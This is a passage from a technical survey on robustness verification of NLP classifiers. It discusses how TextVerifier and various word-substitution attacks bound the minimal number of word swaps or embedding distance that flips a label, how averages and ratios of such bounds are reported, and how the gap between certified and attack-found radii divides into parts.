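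TextVerifier then restores each changed word on its own, ranks the words by how much restoring them matters, and restores them cumulatively, starting with the least important. In the example, restoring the second word raises the margin from −3 to −2, so the label stays changed. Restoring the first word as well raises the margin to 7, which brings back the original label, so the first word has to stay changed. The final witness changes two words. No single swap removes more than 9 of the 14 points, so two is the exact radius.

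The clean-up cannot find a pair of words that the greedy search never tried. If two swaps flip the label together but have almost no effect separately, the search ranks both near the bottom. The exhaustive check for p = 2 finds such a pair.

Sun and Ruan also claim that the upper bound never rises from one round to the next, because steps of p + 1 words include stronger moves than steps of p words. But a stronger move also uses more words, so the finished witness may not be smaller. The claim holds if the program keeps the smallest witness from all rounds, which is easy to add.

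### Where the two bounds meet

Sun and Ruan define the maximal safe radius in two ways that differ by one. One is the largest number of changes that never flips the label, and the other is the smallest number that can flip it. TextVerifier stops at p when it finds that changing p words flips the label, so it reports the smallest number that can flip it, and the largest safe number is p − 1. Yang and colleagues report the largest safe number, so a reader has to add one to their radius before comparing it with TextVerifier's.

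The lower bound before the last round follows the other convention. For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, TextVerifier gave a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 9 after the first round, and both bounds reached 3 in the third. But once every one-word swap has failed, changing the label takes at least two swaps, so the first interval could have been 2 to 9. Similarly, if all two-word changes fail and the program already has a three-word witness, the radius must be 3, but TextVerifier would still record bounds of 2 and 3 and spend time on the round for p = 3, which is by far the slowest.

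TextVerifier can stop at any time and report the midpoint of its bounds as an estimate. For the Yelp review, this would have been 5 ± 4 after the first round. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true value, which was 3, but the midpoint need not be close to it.

BERT classified almost 900 of 1,000 sentences correctly, and the bounds met by p = 2 for over 850. The radii of these sentences are therefore known exactly, and one or two swaps are enough to change BERT's label. The result depends heavily on the synonym lists. With five synonyms per word, Yang and colleagues found that a BERT classifier kept its label on 60% of film-review sentences under every change of up to two words.

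If no combination of swaps flips the label, the radius is infinite. Sun and Ruan's convergence proof instead sets both bounds to q, the number of replaceable words, but no label-flipping example would support that upper bound.

### The reported averages

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) released *TextAttack*, an open-source library of published attacks. Sun and Ruan used it to run six attacks and compared the resulting upper bounds with TextVerifier's from the first round (p = 1). The datasets are MR (film-review sentences), IMDB, Yelp and AG (news reports in four categories). Each cell gives the average number of changed words, followed by the standard deviation. GA stands for genetic algorithm and PSO for particle swarm optimization, two methods that improve a population of candidate texts.

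| Dataset, model | GA | TextBugger | PSO | BERT-Attack | PWWS | TextFooler | TextVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | 2.95 ± 1.83 | 2.56 ± 1.98 | 3.39 ± 3.38 | 2.23 ± 1.86 | 2.51 ± 1.90 | 3.15 ± 2.56 | 1.57 ± 1.00 |
| MR, CNN | 2.77 ± 1.68 | 2.68 ± 1.95 | 2.63 ± 2.57 | 1.89 ± 2.12 | 2.09 ± 1.42 | 2.14 ± 1.27 | 1.46 ± 0.70 |
| MR, LSTM | 2.80 ± 1.84 | 2.43 ± 1.83 | 2.40 ± 2.44 | 1.65 ± 1.46 | 2.00 ± 1.42 | 1.99 ± 1.36 | 1.46 ± 0.72 |
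| IMDB, BERT | 9.02 ± 7.16 | 18.23 ± 23.64 | 4.87 ± 6.26 | 5.42 ± 6.89 | 8.95 ± 13.41 | 15.55 ± 19.05 | 4.50 ± 3.79 |
| IMDB, CNN | 8.95 ± 6.47 | 6.13 ± 5.13 | 5.02 ± 4.28 | 2.78 ± 2.61 | 2.97 ± 2.20 | 3.70 ± 2.52 | 2.12 ± 1.00 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 8.39 ± 6.44 | 6.40 ± 5.53 | 4.75 ± 4.34 | 3.56 ± 3.48 | 3.38 ± 2.73 | 4.03 ± 3.16 | 3.10 ± 2.43 |
| Yelp, BERT | 9.39 ± 6.69 | 12.50 ± 12.46 | 6.67 ± 4.58 | 6.10 ± 7.34 | 6.80 ± 7.74 | 9.59 ± 10.09 | 4.12 ± 2.58 |
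| Yelp, CNN | 7.62 ± 6.35 | 7.90 ± 6.07 | 5.58 ± 4.73 | 4.02 ± 3.78 | 4.23 ± 2.84 | 4.68 ± 3.01 | 3.55 ± 2.79 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 6.80 ± 5.16 | 6.68 ± 5.02 | 5.35 ± 4.10 | 3.97 ± 3.37 | 3.60 ± 2.42 | 4.00 ± 2.64 | 3.58 ± 3.07 |
| AG, BERT | 5.96 ± 3.22 | 7.30 ± 5.40 | 9.22 ± 5.28 | 6.48 ± 5.23 | 6.67 ± 5.28 | 8.82 ± 6.17 | 3.67 ± 3.06 |
| AG, CNN | 7.20 ± 3.85 | 6.72 ± 4.31 | 7.60 ± 3.98 | 5.48 ± 4.80 | 5.59 ± 3.79 | 5.87 ± 3.61 | 2.72 ± 1.58 |
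| AG, LSTM | 5.98 ± 3.90 | 7.48 ± 5.20 | 7.76 ± 4.24 | 6.59 ± 4.81 | 6.43 ± 4.47 | 6.93 ± 4.70 | 3.76 ± 2.71 |

TextVerifier has the lowest average in all twelve rows and the lowest standard deviation in every row except the LSTM on Yelp. Sun and Ruan treat lower values of both as better. For the LSTM on Yelp, TextVerifier's average is below PWWS's (3.58 against 3.60), but its standard deviation is larger (3.07 against 2.42). If each of these averages covers about 900 texts, an unpaired comparison has a standard error of about 0.13, so a difference of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from chance.

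For BERT on MR, TextVerifier's average of 1.57 means that at least 43% of its witnesses change only one word. All the others change at least two, so a smaller share of one-word witnesses would push the average above 1.57. TextVerifier cannot miss a one-word witness because it tries every one-word swap on its lists. Part of its advantage over the other attacks therefore comes from exhaustive search, which needs more classifier runs on short texts than a greedy attack does.

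The standard deviation of 23.64 printed for TextBugger against BERT on IMDB looks wrong. Sun and Ruan list a maximum text length of 50 for IMDB, and TextBugger's average is 18.23 words. With that average, the standard deviation would be largest if every witness changed either one word or all 50, and even then it would be only √((18.23 − 1)(50 − 18.23)), or about 23.4. A realistic mixture of distances would give much less. TextBugger may have run on longer texts, or the program may have counted its changes differently. In either case, its average is not comparable with TextVerifier's.

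### What a lower average means

The upper bound on text i is U_i = r_i + s_i, where r_i is the true radius and s_i is the slack, the amount by which the bound exceeds the radius. The average bound is therefore the average radius plus the average slack. If two attacks succeed on the same texts, with the same model and perturbation set, the average radius is the same for both. The attack with the lower average bound then has less slack on average, so Sun and Ruan's reading is correct.

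But their averages include only successful adversarial examples, and they report no success rates. Suppose attack A finds adversarial examples for four texts, at distances 1, 1, 2 and 8. Attack B finds them for the first three texts, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and fails on the fourth. B has the lower average, 2 against 3, only because it failed on the text where A's distance was largest. A's bound is at least as tight on every text.

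An attack that tries only one-word changes has an average distance of exactly 1 over its successes and a standard deviation of 0, the best possible values, however often it fails. One example is TextAttack's "pruthi" recipe, which imitates typing errors and, according to the current documentation, changes at most one word by default. Morris and colleagues tested this recipe and TextFooler on an LSTM that classifies film-review sentences. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 59.0% under the typing errors and to 2.2% under TextFooler, so the attacks succeeded on about 24% and 97% of the correctly classified sentences. A ranking by average distance over successes would still put the typing errors first.

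Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews per model using their own beam search, which looks ahead to choose the next position. Its successful attacks changed an average of 3.11% of the words for an LSTM and 2.87% for BERT, which makes BERT look more fragile. However, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of the reviews for the LSTM and 89.9% for BERT, so BERT's average leaves out more of the resistant reviews. Exhaustive checks on about 200 reviews per model also favoured BERT, with 62% of its reviews surviving every change of up to three words, against 55% for the LSTM. With samples this small, that difference could be due to chance, but the difference in attack success rates is too large for that.

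A low average, even if correct, describes only the worst swaps, so a text can have a nearby witness even if random swaps rarely change its label. The successful attacks on BERT changed an average of 4.52 words in reviews that averaged 215 words. Yang and colleagues also drew 5,000 random variants of each text, with up to a quarter of the words changed. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT kept the correct label on more than 90% of the variants.

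### What the standard deviation measures

The standard deviation of the upper bounds mixes differences between texts with differences in the quality of the attack. To separate them, subtract the averages from U_i = r_i + s_i:

U_i − Ū = (r_i − r̄) + (s_i − s̄).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the texts gives

Var(U) = Var(r) + Var(s) + 2 Cov(r, s).

Var(r) is the true variation in robustness, which no attack can change, and Var(s) is the variation in slack. The covariance is positive if the attack overshoots more on robust texts and negative if it overshoots more on fragile ones. The following example uses four texts with true radii 1, 1, 2 and 8, and three methods that all give valid upper bounds.

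| Upper bounds | Var(r) | Var(s) | 2 Cov(r, s) | Var(U) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 8 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | −17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 12 | 8.5 | 3 | 10 | 21.5 | 4.6 |

A method with a lower standard deviation can be better or much worse. The exact method has a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 4.6 for a method that is exact on three texts but overshoots on the hardest one. A useless method that always returns 9 has a standard deviation of 0, because its slack is largest where the radius is smallest and the two cancel.

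Real attacks don't return a constant, and their slack probably grows with the radius, since a long witness has more room for unnecessary changes. If so, the covariance between slack and radius is positive, and a tighter attack tends to have a smaller spread. This may be why high averages and high spreads mostly occur together in Sun and Ruan's results. But the average measures the slack more directly, so the spread adds little evidence of tightness. If attacks fail on different texts, even Var(r) differs between them. PWWS's smaller spread on Yelp could mean that its slack varies less, or that it failed on the most robust reviews.

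The standard deviation is still useful for estimating the sampling error of an average, and it can reveal a skewed distribution. PWWS changes 8.95 words on average for BERT on IMDB, with a standard deviation of 13.41. Since every witness changes at least one word, a standard deviation this large means that a few witnesses change very many. Most witnesses probably change fewer words than the average.

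### Which witnesses count

A witness gives an upper bound only if it belongs to the perturbation set that the lower bound covers. Suppose TextVerifier proves that no single synonym swap changes the label, so the radius, the fewest swaps that change it, is at least 2. TextBugger then changes the label by misspelling one word, which gives a witness at distance 1. Both results can be correct, because the misspelling is not on the synonym list and so gives no upper bound on that radius.

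The six attacks do not share a perturbation set. Morris and colleagues list these components for the versions in their library, all of which also leave very common words such as "the" unchanged:

| Attack | Source of the changes | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GA | Neighbours in synonym-adjusted embeddings | Limits on embedding distance and share of words changed; language-model check |
| TextFooler | Neighbours in synonym-adjusted embeddings | Limit on embedding distance; same part of speech; similar sentence meaning |
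| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary of related words | None |
| PSO | HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning | None |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the position | Limit on number of words changed; similar sentence meaning |
| TextBugger | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters | Similar sentence meaning |

Only GA and TextFooler draw on the same kind of embeddings as TextVerifier, and both add conditions. An attack's name is also not enough to identify its perturbation set, because settings can differ. The original BERT-Attack used 48 candidates per word, while TextAttack's current documentation lists a default of 8.

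Witnesses are harder to find in a smaller perturbation set. Some of TextVerifier's advantage over TextFooler may come from looser rules, because several of its published witnesses would probably fail a strict check of grammar or meaning. For example, it replaces "biking" with "motorcyclists" in "A man with headphones is biking." The result is a valid witness for TextVerifier's own perturbation set, because its lists allow the replacement, but it is weak evidence that a harmless rewording can fool the classifier.

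In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the perturbation set. They ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier on MR with three sources of synonyms, each with its own checks on meaning and grammar. The search succeeded on 20.6% of the texts with neighbours in synonym-adjusted embeddings, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. The search method mattered less when the set was fixed. With the embedding neighbours, ten methods had success rates between 17.0% and 21.8%. They conclude that the set must stay the same to tell whether a new attack searches better or merely has more options.

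A researcher can make the comparison valid in two ways. The first is to give every attack the same list of synonyms and the same positions, as Yang and colleagues did. This is easy in TextAttack because the library separates the search from the source of the changes. The second is to run the attacks as published and discard every witness with a change that is not on the verifier's list. This filter keeps the remaining bounds valid but puts attacks with other word sources at a disadvantage, because they used part of their search on changes that don't count.

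### Better ways to report upper bounds

When two attacks both succeed on a text, the most informative figure is the difference between their bounds. The true radius r_i cancels, because (r_i + s_i) − (r_i + t_i) = s_i − t_i, where s_i and t_i are the two slacks. This removes the variation between fragile and robust texts from the comparison, so even a small difference in tightness becomes visible.

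Yang and colleagues plot such pairs for IMDB and count how often each attack finds the strictly smallest witness. For the LSTM, their method finds it on 599 of 1,000 reviews, and the two competing attacks, TextFooler and a particle-swarm method, never do. They describe the remaining 401 reviews as ties, but their method failed on 11 reviews, so there were at most 390 ties. On MR, their method succeeds on 655 of 880 sentences but finds the strictly smallest witness for only 33. On short texts the best attacks mostly find witnesses of the same size, which an average alone would not show.

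Comparing attacks only on texts where all of them succeed removes the bias between attacks, but it also removes the robust texts. Yoo and colleagues do this when they compare how many words each search changes. On Yelp, with BERT and the embedding neighbours, a beam search that keeps eight candidates changes 3.20% of the words, and a quick greedy search that ranks the words once at the start changes 6.48%. The greedy search's distance is about twice as large, while the success rates differ by less, at 42.7% for the beam search and 33.2% for the greedy search. But the weakest search they test succeeds on only 29.9% of the reviews, so the comparison covers at most that share.

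To use all texts, one can treat a failure as a censored value, known only to lie beyond some limit. If an attack may change up to ten words and finds nothing, its result is "more than 10". This describes the attack but does not bound the radius, because the search may have missed a closer witness. In the earlier example, A's results are 1, 1, 2 and 8, and B's are 1, 2, 3 and "more than 10". The medians are 1.5 and 2.5, which correctly puts A first. The median can be computed without guessing the censored values as long as fewer than half the texts are censored.

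An average with a common cap also works. If every failure counts as 10, A averages 3 and B averages 4. The cap has to appear next to the average, because a cap of 20 would raise B's average to 6.5 and leave A's at 3.

Yang and colleagues' exhaustive checks of 200 film-review sentences from MR show how much these choices matter on real data. The checks give the exact distribution of distances to the nearest label change, for distances of up to four swaps.

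| Swaps needed to change the label | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% |
| More than 4, or impossible | 22% | 32.5% |

Over only the sentences whose label changed, the LSTM needs an average of 1.87 swaps and BERT 2.27. The medians over all sentences are 2 and 3. If we count each sentence whose label did not change as 5 swaps, the averages over all sentences are 2.56 and 3.16, and the true averages cannot be lower. Leaving out the unchanged sentences thus understates both models' robustness. It also changes the difference between the models, which is 0.4 swaps without those sentences and 0.6 if each counts as 5.

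Plotting the share of texts that survive at each distance avoids the need to choose a single summary. Yang and colleagues plot these curves for all three of their attacks. When attacks are compared on the same texts and perturbation set, a lower curve means a tighter attack at that distance. If two curves cross, one attack is better at finding short witnesses and the other is better at breaking robust texts. A curve's final height is the attack's failure rate.

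Survival curves need more care if the limit differs from text to text. Yang and colleagues accept only witnesses that change less than 25% of the words, so a failure on an 8-word sentence means that the search found no witness that changes one word, while a failure on a 200-word review means that it found none that changes up to 49. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is standard in medical statistics for handling patients who leave a study early, can combine such results. But it assumes that a text's limit is unrelated to the number of changes the text needs, and longer texts, which have higher limits, may well need more changes. Separate curves for short and long texts reduce this problem.

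Averaging the percentage of words changed gives more weight to changes in short reviews, where each word is a larger share of the text. Yang and colleagues' attack changes 4.52 words on average, which is 2.1% of the average review length of 215 words, but the average of the per-review percentages is 2.87%. Two attacks can rank differently in words and in percentages if one is tighter on short texts and the other on long ones.

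## Measuring the gap between the two bounds

Upper bounds alone can rank attacks, but they don't show how far any attack is from the true radius. That also requires a lower bound for the same text, model, norm and perturbed words.

### What a wide gap leaves open

Suppose a verifier proves a radius of 0.07 for a text and the nearest known witness is 1.1 away. The true radius could be anywhere between those values. If it is 0.08, the classifier is fragile, the verifier is almost exact and the attack missed a much closer witness. If it is 1.05, the classifier is robust, the verifier is weak and the attack is nearly perfect.

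The gap doesn't matter for some decisions. If a user needs robustness up to 0.05, the lower bound is enough to confirm it, and if the user needs 1.2, the witness is enough to rule it out. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a verification program that saves time by running quick gradient attacks first and reporting a failure as soon as one succeeds. It starts the slower proof only if the attacks find nothing within a time limit, ten seconds by default.

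If the user needs a radius of 0.5 and it lies between an input's lower and upper bounds, the bounds don't show whether the classifier is robust enough on that input. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the "certification gap" as the share of correctly classified inputs whose lower bound is below the required radius and whose upper bound is above it.

We can conclude from the bounds that model A is more robust than model B on a text only if A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. If A just has the larger lower bound, it may only be easier to verify. Ranking two sound verifiers on the same model and text is simpler, because the larger lower bound is always the tighter one. But without an upper bound, we can't limit how much a better verifier could raise the lower bound.

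Some uses of the bounds depend only on their order. Shi and colleagues used certified radii to find the words that matter most to a prediction, treating a word as important if a small change to it can flip the label. They tested this on 100 SST sentences, using the dataset's sentiment ratings for single words, which run from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The words with the smallest lower bounds, relative to the length of their embeddings, were 0.57 points from neutral on average, compared with 0.01 for those with the largest. Upper bounds separated the words less clearly, with averages of 0.45 and 0.24, perhaps because an upper bound depends on which other words lie nearby. However, the ratings describe the words and not the model, so they can't confirm that the lower bounds put the true radii in the right order.

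### Difference, ratio and log ratio

For a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the same text, there are three simple measures:

- the gap, U − L, which has the same unit as the distance;
- the tightness ratio, L/U, which is 100% when the bounds meet;
- the log ratio, ln(U/L), which is 0 when the bounds meet.

The gap is easy to interpret if the distance counts words, since a gap of 2 means the bounds differ by two words. Embedding distances have no natural unit. If a network's first layer is an ordinary weighted sum, multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing that layer's weights by 10 leaves every text's scores unchanged. The gap becomes ten times larger, while the ratio and the log ratio stay the same.

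Because the true radius r is at most U, the tightness ratio L/U is at most L/r, the fraction of the true radius that the verifier has proved. A ratio of 69% therefore means that the verifier has proved at least 69% of the true radius. A low ratio such as 7% is harder to interpret, because even an exact verifier can have a ratio that low if the attack is poor.

The log ratio is better for very loose bounds. Ratios of 0.01% and 0.001% both round to zero, but their log ratios are 9.2 and 11.5. Halving the ratio always raises the log ratio by the same amount, whether the ratio falls from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. If the lower bound is zero, the log ratio is infinite.

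Other studies measure the gap in the margin at a fixed radius, comparing the verifier's lower bound on the smallest margin with the smallest margin an attack can reach. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) does this for image classifiers over a range of radii. It argues that every fast relaxation must become loose at large radii because exact verification is NP-hard, but that this looseness doesn't matter once the attack has pushed the margin below zero.

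A margin ratio can differ a lot from a radius ratio. In the small ReLU network used earlier, linear bound propagation proves a margin of 0.25 at ε = 0.75, where the true minimum is 0.5, so the margin ratio is 50%. But it certifies a radius of 0.833 where the true radius is 1, so the radius ratio is 83%.

### Averaging over texts and over words

The ratio of the average lower bound to the average upper bound and the average of each text's ratio are both correct, but they measure different things. Suppose two texts have the bounds (1, 2) and (1, 10). The lower bounds average 1 and the upper bounds average 6, so the ratio of the averages is 17%. The texts' own ratios are 50% and 10%, so the average of the ratios is 30%.

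The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with each text's upper bound as its weight:

(ΣL_i) / (ΣU_i) = Σ U_i (L_i/U_i) / ΣU_i.

Here the second text counts five times as much as the first in the ratio of averages, so that ratio mostly describes texts with distant witnesses, while the average of ratios describes a typical text. The two can differ a great deal if the ratio varies with the radius or the margin. The average log ratio, converted back to a ratio, is 22%. Its advantage is that it gives the same result whether one starts from L/U or U/L. Without logarithms, the factors U/L are 2 and 10 and average 6, which corresponds to 17%, not the 30% obtained by averaging L/U.

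If only one word may change, each position in the text has its own pair of bounds, and these need a summary too. Suppose a two-word text has bounds of 0.10 and 0.70 for the first word and 0.20 and 0.30 for the second. The radius of the weakest word must lie between the smaller lower bound, 0.10, and the smaller upper bound, 0.30, even though these come from different words. These minimums are the right summary if an attacker can choose which word to change. The averages, 0.15 and 0.50, bound the expected radius of a word picked at random.

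An average upper bound becomes infinite if even one position has no replacement that changes the label, whereas the minimum is finite as long as at least one position has such a replacement.

### The first measurements on transformers

Shi and colleagues, who were to their knowledge the first to verify transformers, compared their lower bounds with upper bounds. For each setting, they perturbed one word at a time in 10 texts of at most 32 words. To get the upper bound for a position, they tried every word in the vocabulary and kept the closest one that changed the label. The table gives the minimum and the average of the bounds over positions, each averaged over the 10 texts.

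| Dataset | Layers | Norm | Upper bound (min / avg) | Lower bound (min / avg) | Ratio (min / avg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | L1 | 9.085 / 13.917 | 1.423 / 1.809 | 16% / 13% |
| Yelp | 1 | L2 | 0.695 / 1.005 | 0.384 / 0.483 | 55% / 48% |
| Yelp | 1 | L-infinity | 0.117 / 0.155 | 0.034 / 0.043 | 29% / 27% |
| Yelp | 2 | L1 | 10.228 / 15.452 | 0.389 / 0.512 | 4% / 3% |
| Yelp | 2 | L2 | 0.773 / 1.103 | 0.116 / 0.149 | 15% / 14% |
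| Yelp | 2 | L-infinity | 0.122 / 0.161 | 0.010 / 0.013 | 9% / 8% |
| Yelp | 3 | L1 | 11.137 / 15.041 | 0.152 / 0.284 | 1% / 2% |
| Yelp | 3 | L2 | 0.826 / 1.090 | 0.042 / 0.072 | 5% / 7% |
| Yelp | 3 | L-infinity | 0.136 / 0.187 | 0.004 / 0.006 | 3% / 3% |
| SST | 1 | L1 | 7.418 / 8.849 | 2.503 / 2.689 | 34% / 30% |
| SST | 1 | L2 | 0.560 / 0.658 | 0.418 / 0.454 | 75% / 69% |
| SST | 1 | L-infinity | 0.091 / 0.111 | 0.033 / 0.036 | 36% / 32% |
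| SST | 2 | L1 | 6.781 / 8.367 | 1.919 / 1.969 | 28% / 24% |
| SST | 2 | L2 | 0.520 / 0.628 | 0.305 / 0.315 | 59% / 50% |
| SST | 2 | L-infinity | 0.085 / 0.105 | 0.024 / 0.024 | 28% / 23% |
| SST | 3 | L1 | 6.475 / 7.877 | 1.007 / 1.031 | 16% / 13% |
| SST | 3 | L2 | 0.497 / 0.590 | 0.169 / 0.173 | 34% / 29% |
| SST | 3 | L-infinity | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 16% / 13% |

The printed percentages match the ratios of the averages, up to rounding. Each setting has only ten texts and no reported measure of spread, so small differences between rows mean little.

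The average ratio falls substantially as layers are added. On Yelp in L2, it falls from 48% with one layer to 14% with two and 7% with three. The upper bound barely changes, so almost all of the fall comes from the lower bound. On SST, the ratio falls more slowly, from 69% to 50% to 29%.

The ratio also depends strongly on the norm. For the one-layer Yelp model it is 13% in L1, 48% in L2 and 27% in L-infinity. Even a perfect verifier would give different ratios in the three norms, so these figures don't show that the verifier handles L2 best. For example, the linear classifier from the first section has exact radii of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.286. The replacement word that changed its label moved the embedding by (−0.5, −0.3), a change of length 0.8, 0.58 and 0.5 in the same norms. The ratios are therefore 63%, 69% and 57%, even though every lower bound is exact.

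The effect is larger in higher dimensions. The worst L1 perturbation of a linear classifier changes a single coordinate, and the worst L-infinity perturbation changes all coordinates by the same amount, but a move to a real word does neither. If the weights and the word's displacement were random normal vectors with 256 coordinates, the size of these models' hidden vectors, a linear classifier's L1 and L-infinity ratios would each be about 40% of its L2 ratio. On SST, the L1 and L-infinity ratios are between 40% and 50% of the L2 ratio at every depth, so this effect could account for most of the difference between norms there. On Yelp, the L1 ratio is about a quarter of the L2 ratio, so something else must contribute.

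All the models in the table lack the division in layer normalization. The ratio is a better measure than the lower bound of how much Shi and colleagues gained by removing it. With standard normalization, the one-layer Yelp model had an average upper bound of 15.384 and a ratio of about 0.13%. Removing the division raised the lower bound 25-fold and cut the upper bound to a fifteenth, so the ratio rose nearly 400-fold. The upper bound may have changed because the embeddings have a different scale. Standard normalization right after the embedding layer cancels the length of the embeddings, so the model's output doesn't depend on it. Removing layer normalization altogether gave a similar ratio of 49%, which suggests that the division causes nearly all of the looseness that layer normalization adds.

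For two perturbed words, Shi and colleagues report only lower bounds. They explain that enumeration takes time exponential in the size of the vocabulary, but it is exponential in the number of perturbed words. They could also have reported an upper bound without further computation. Each word has its own ball of radius ε and may stay unchanged, so a witness that changes only one of the two words is also valid when both may change.

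### The trap of a weak baseline

Papers often present a new verifier by dividing its lower bound by an older verifier's. For the Yelp models in L2, this ratio gives a very different impression from the tightness ratio.

| Layers | Lower bound relative to IBP | Lower bound relative to upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 times | 48% |
| 2 | 680,000 times | 14% |
| 3 | 100 million times | 7% |

The new bound improves most on IBP where it covers the smallest fraction of the distance to the nearest witness. A weak enough baseline can make the improvement factor arbitrarily large, but the tightness ratio cannot exceed 100%, and a weak attack can only lower it.

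Shi and colleagues call their gap reasonable because earlier work on feed-forward networks had upper bounds about 10 times the lower bounds. Their own ratios are all below 8 on SST, but with three layers on Yelp the ratio is 15 in L2, about 30 in L-infinity and 53 in L1. The comparison is also poor because those earlier verifiers mostly dealt with image classifiers, for which researchers usually treat every pixel value as a possible input. The gap for word classifiers has another source, because most points around a word's embedding don't correspond to any other word.

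### The three parts of the gap

The chain of inequalities from the first section runs from the proved lower bound L to the continuous radius r_c, the discrete radius r_d and the distance U to the best word witness. Subtracting neighbouring terms splits the gap into three parts that are never negative:

U − L = (U − r_d) + (r_d − r_c) + (r_c − L).

The first part of the gap is search slack, which is how much farther away the word found by the attack is than the nearest real word that changes the label. The second is discreteness, which is how much farther away that nearest word is than the nearest vector that changes the label. The third is relaxation slack, which is the part of the distance to that vector that the verifier failed to prove safe. It also includes small losses from rounding and from stopping the bisection early.

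The ratio splits in the same way, into a product:

L/U = (r_d/U) × (r_c/r_d) × (L/r_c).

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so each part also has a share of the log ratio. As an example with invented figures, let L = 0.07, r_c = 0.2, r_d = 0.8 and U = 1.1.

| Part | Difference | Share of the gap | Ratio | Share of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search slack | 0.30 | 29% | 73% | 12% |
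| Discreteness | 0.60 | 58% | 25% | 50% |
| Relaxation slack | 0.13 | 13% | 35% | 38% |
| Total | 1.03 | 100% | 6.4% | 100% |

The verifier proved only 35% of the continuous radius, r_c. This shortfall makes up 38% of the gap when measured by log ratios but only 13% when measured by differences, where it is the smallest component. The difference makes relaxation slack look small whenever r_c is small compared with the distance to a word, because the slack can never exceed r_c.

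The split also shows how far improvements could narrow the gap. A perfect attack alone would raise the ratio from 6.4% to 9%, and a perfect verifier alone would raise it to 18%. With both, the ratio would still be only 25%. Raising it further requires changing what is verified, for example by replacing the ball with a region that fits the real words more closely.

### Separating the parts

In practice we know L and U but not the two radii between them. An attack that moves the embedding freely, without requiring the result to match a word's embedding, gives an upper bound V on the continuous radius. Suppose such an attack finds a label change at V = 0.25 in the example. The continuous radius then lies between 0.07 and 0.25, so relaxation slack is at most 0.18 and L is at least 28% of the continuous radius. The gap of 0.85 between V and U can only come from discreteness and search slack.

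The attack of this kind that takes the least computation starts from a known word witness. It moves the embedding in a straight line from the original word to the replacement and finds the first point where the label changes. In the linear example, the replacement at distance 0.58 lowers the margin from 2 to −0.7, so the line crosses the boundary 74% of the way along, at a distance of 0.43. The exact continuous radius is 0.4, so this search alone is enough to show that most of the difference between 0.58 and 0.4 comes from discreteness.

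A gradient attack also looks for a better direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original embedding.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding, and take a small step that lowers the margin.
3. If the point has left the ball of radius ε, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the steps run out, then try again from other starting points.

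PGD looks for any point within the ball that changes the label, not for the nearest one. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) contrasts it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly tries to keep the distance small, and adapts PGD to do the same. The adapted version searches a ball so large that the attack almost always succeeds, projects the adversarial examples it finds to reduce their distance, and keeps the nearest. One can also repeat ordinary PGD with smaller and smaller ε.

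The attack has to search the same region that the verifier covers. *NLP Verification* (2024), for example, uses PGD with modified step sizes to find the worst points in a custom region of the embedding space. Only a successful attack gives an upper bound. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that a failed attack at some radius does not guarantee that the model is safe there. If PGD finds no adversarial point closer than the nearest word, the effect of discreteness may be small, or PGD may have got stuck.

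A tighter verifier narrows the range by raising the lower bound. If a second sound verifier proves a larger radius for the same text, the increase must have been slack in the first verifier's relaxation. This conclusion doesn't depend on the upper bound or the vocabulary.

### Studies that attacked the continuous space

Image classifiers allow the cleanest comparison because proofs and attacks both work on pixels, so discreteness plays no role. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, compared PGD with verifiers based on linear programming. On ten images of handwritten digits, the PGD distances were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so the lower bounds were 67% to 20% of the PGD distances. For networks trained to be easy to verify, the factor was below 1.5. Solving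 more linear programs gave tighter bounds than a fast greedy method but did not close the gap. Gaps of this size can therefore come from loose relaxations and imperfect attack searches alone, without any discreteness.

Ko and colleagues list certified radii for recurrent networks next to the distances found by an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack. In their examples from a question classifier, however, they show only the lower bound for each word, so they give no gap for text.

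In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient attack on the embeddings of BERT-tiny, a two-layer text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. For each of 100 film-review texts, they perturbed all eight tokens at once, using 2,000 random perturbations and PGD from five starting points. At an L-infinity radius of 0.002, their method certified 95 texts and 98 survived the attack, so at most three were undecided. In the same experiment on GPT-2, with the next word as the label, the method certified 20 of 50 texts at that radius and 45 survived, which left half undecided.

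These results show little about the distance to a real word. The closest two tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary are 0.030 apart in L-infinity, and a token's nearest neighbour is typically 0.106 away. A ball of radius 0.002 around a token contains no other token, so the certificates do not guarantee robustness to any token substitution. The gap between the bounds can therefore be narrow at a small fixed radius even when the certified radius is far smaller than the distance to the nearest word that changes the label.

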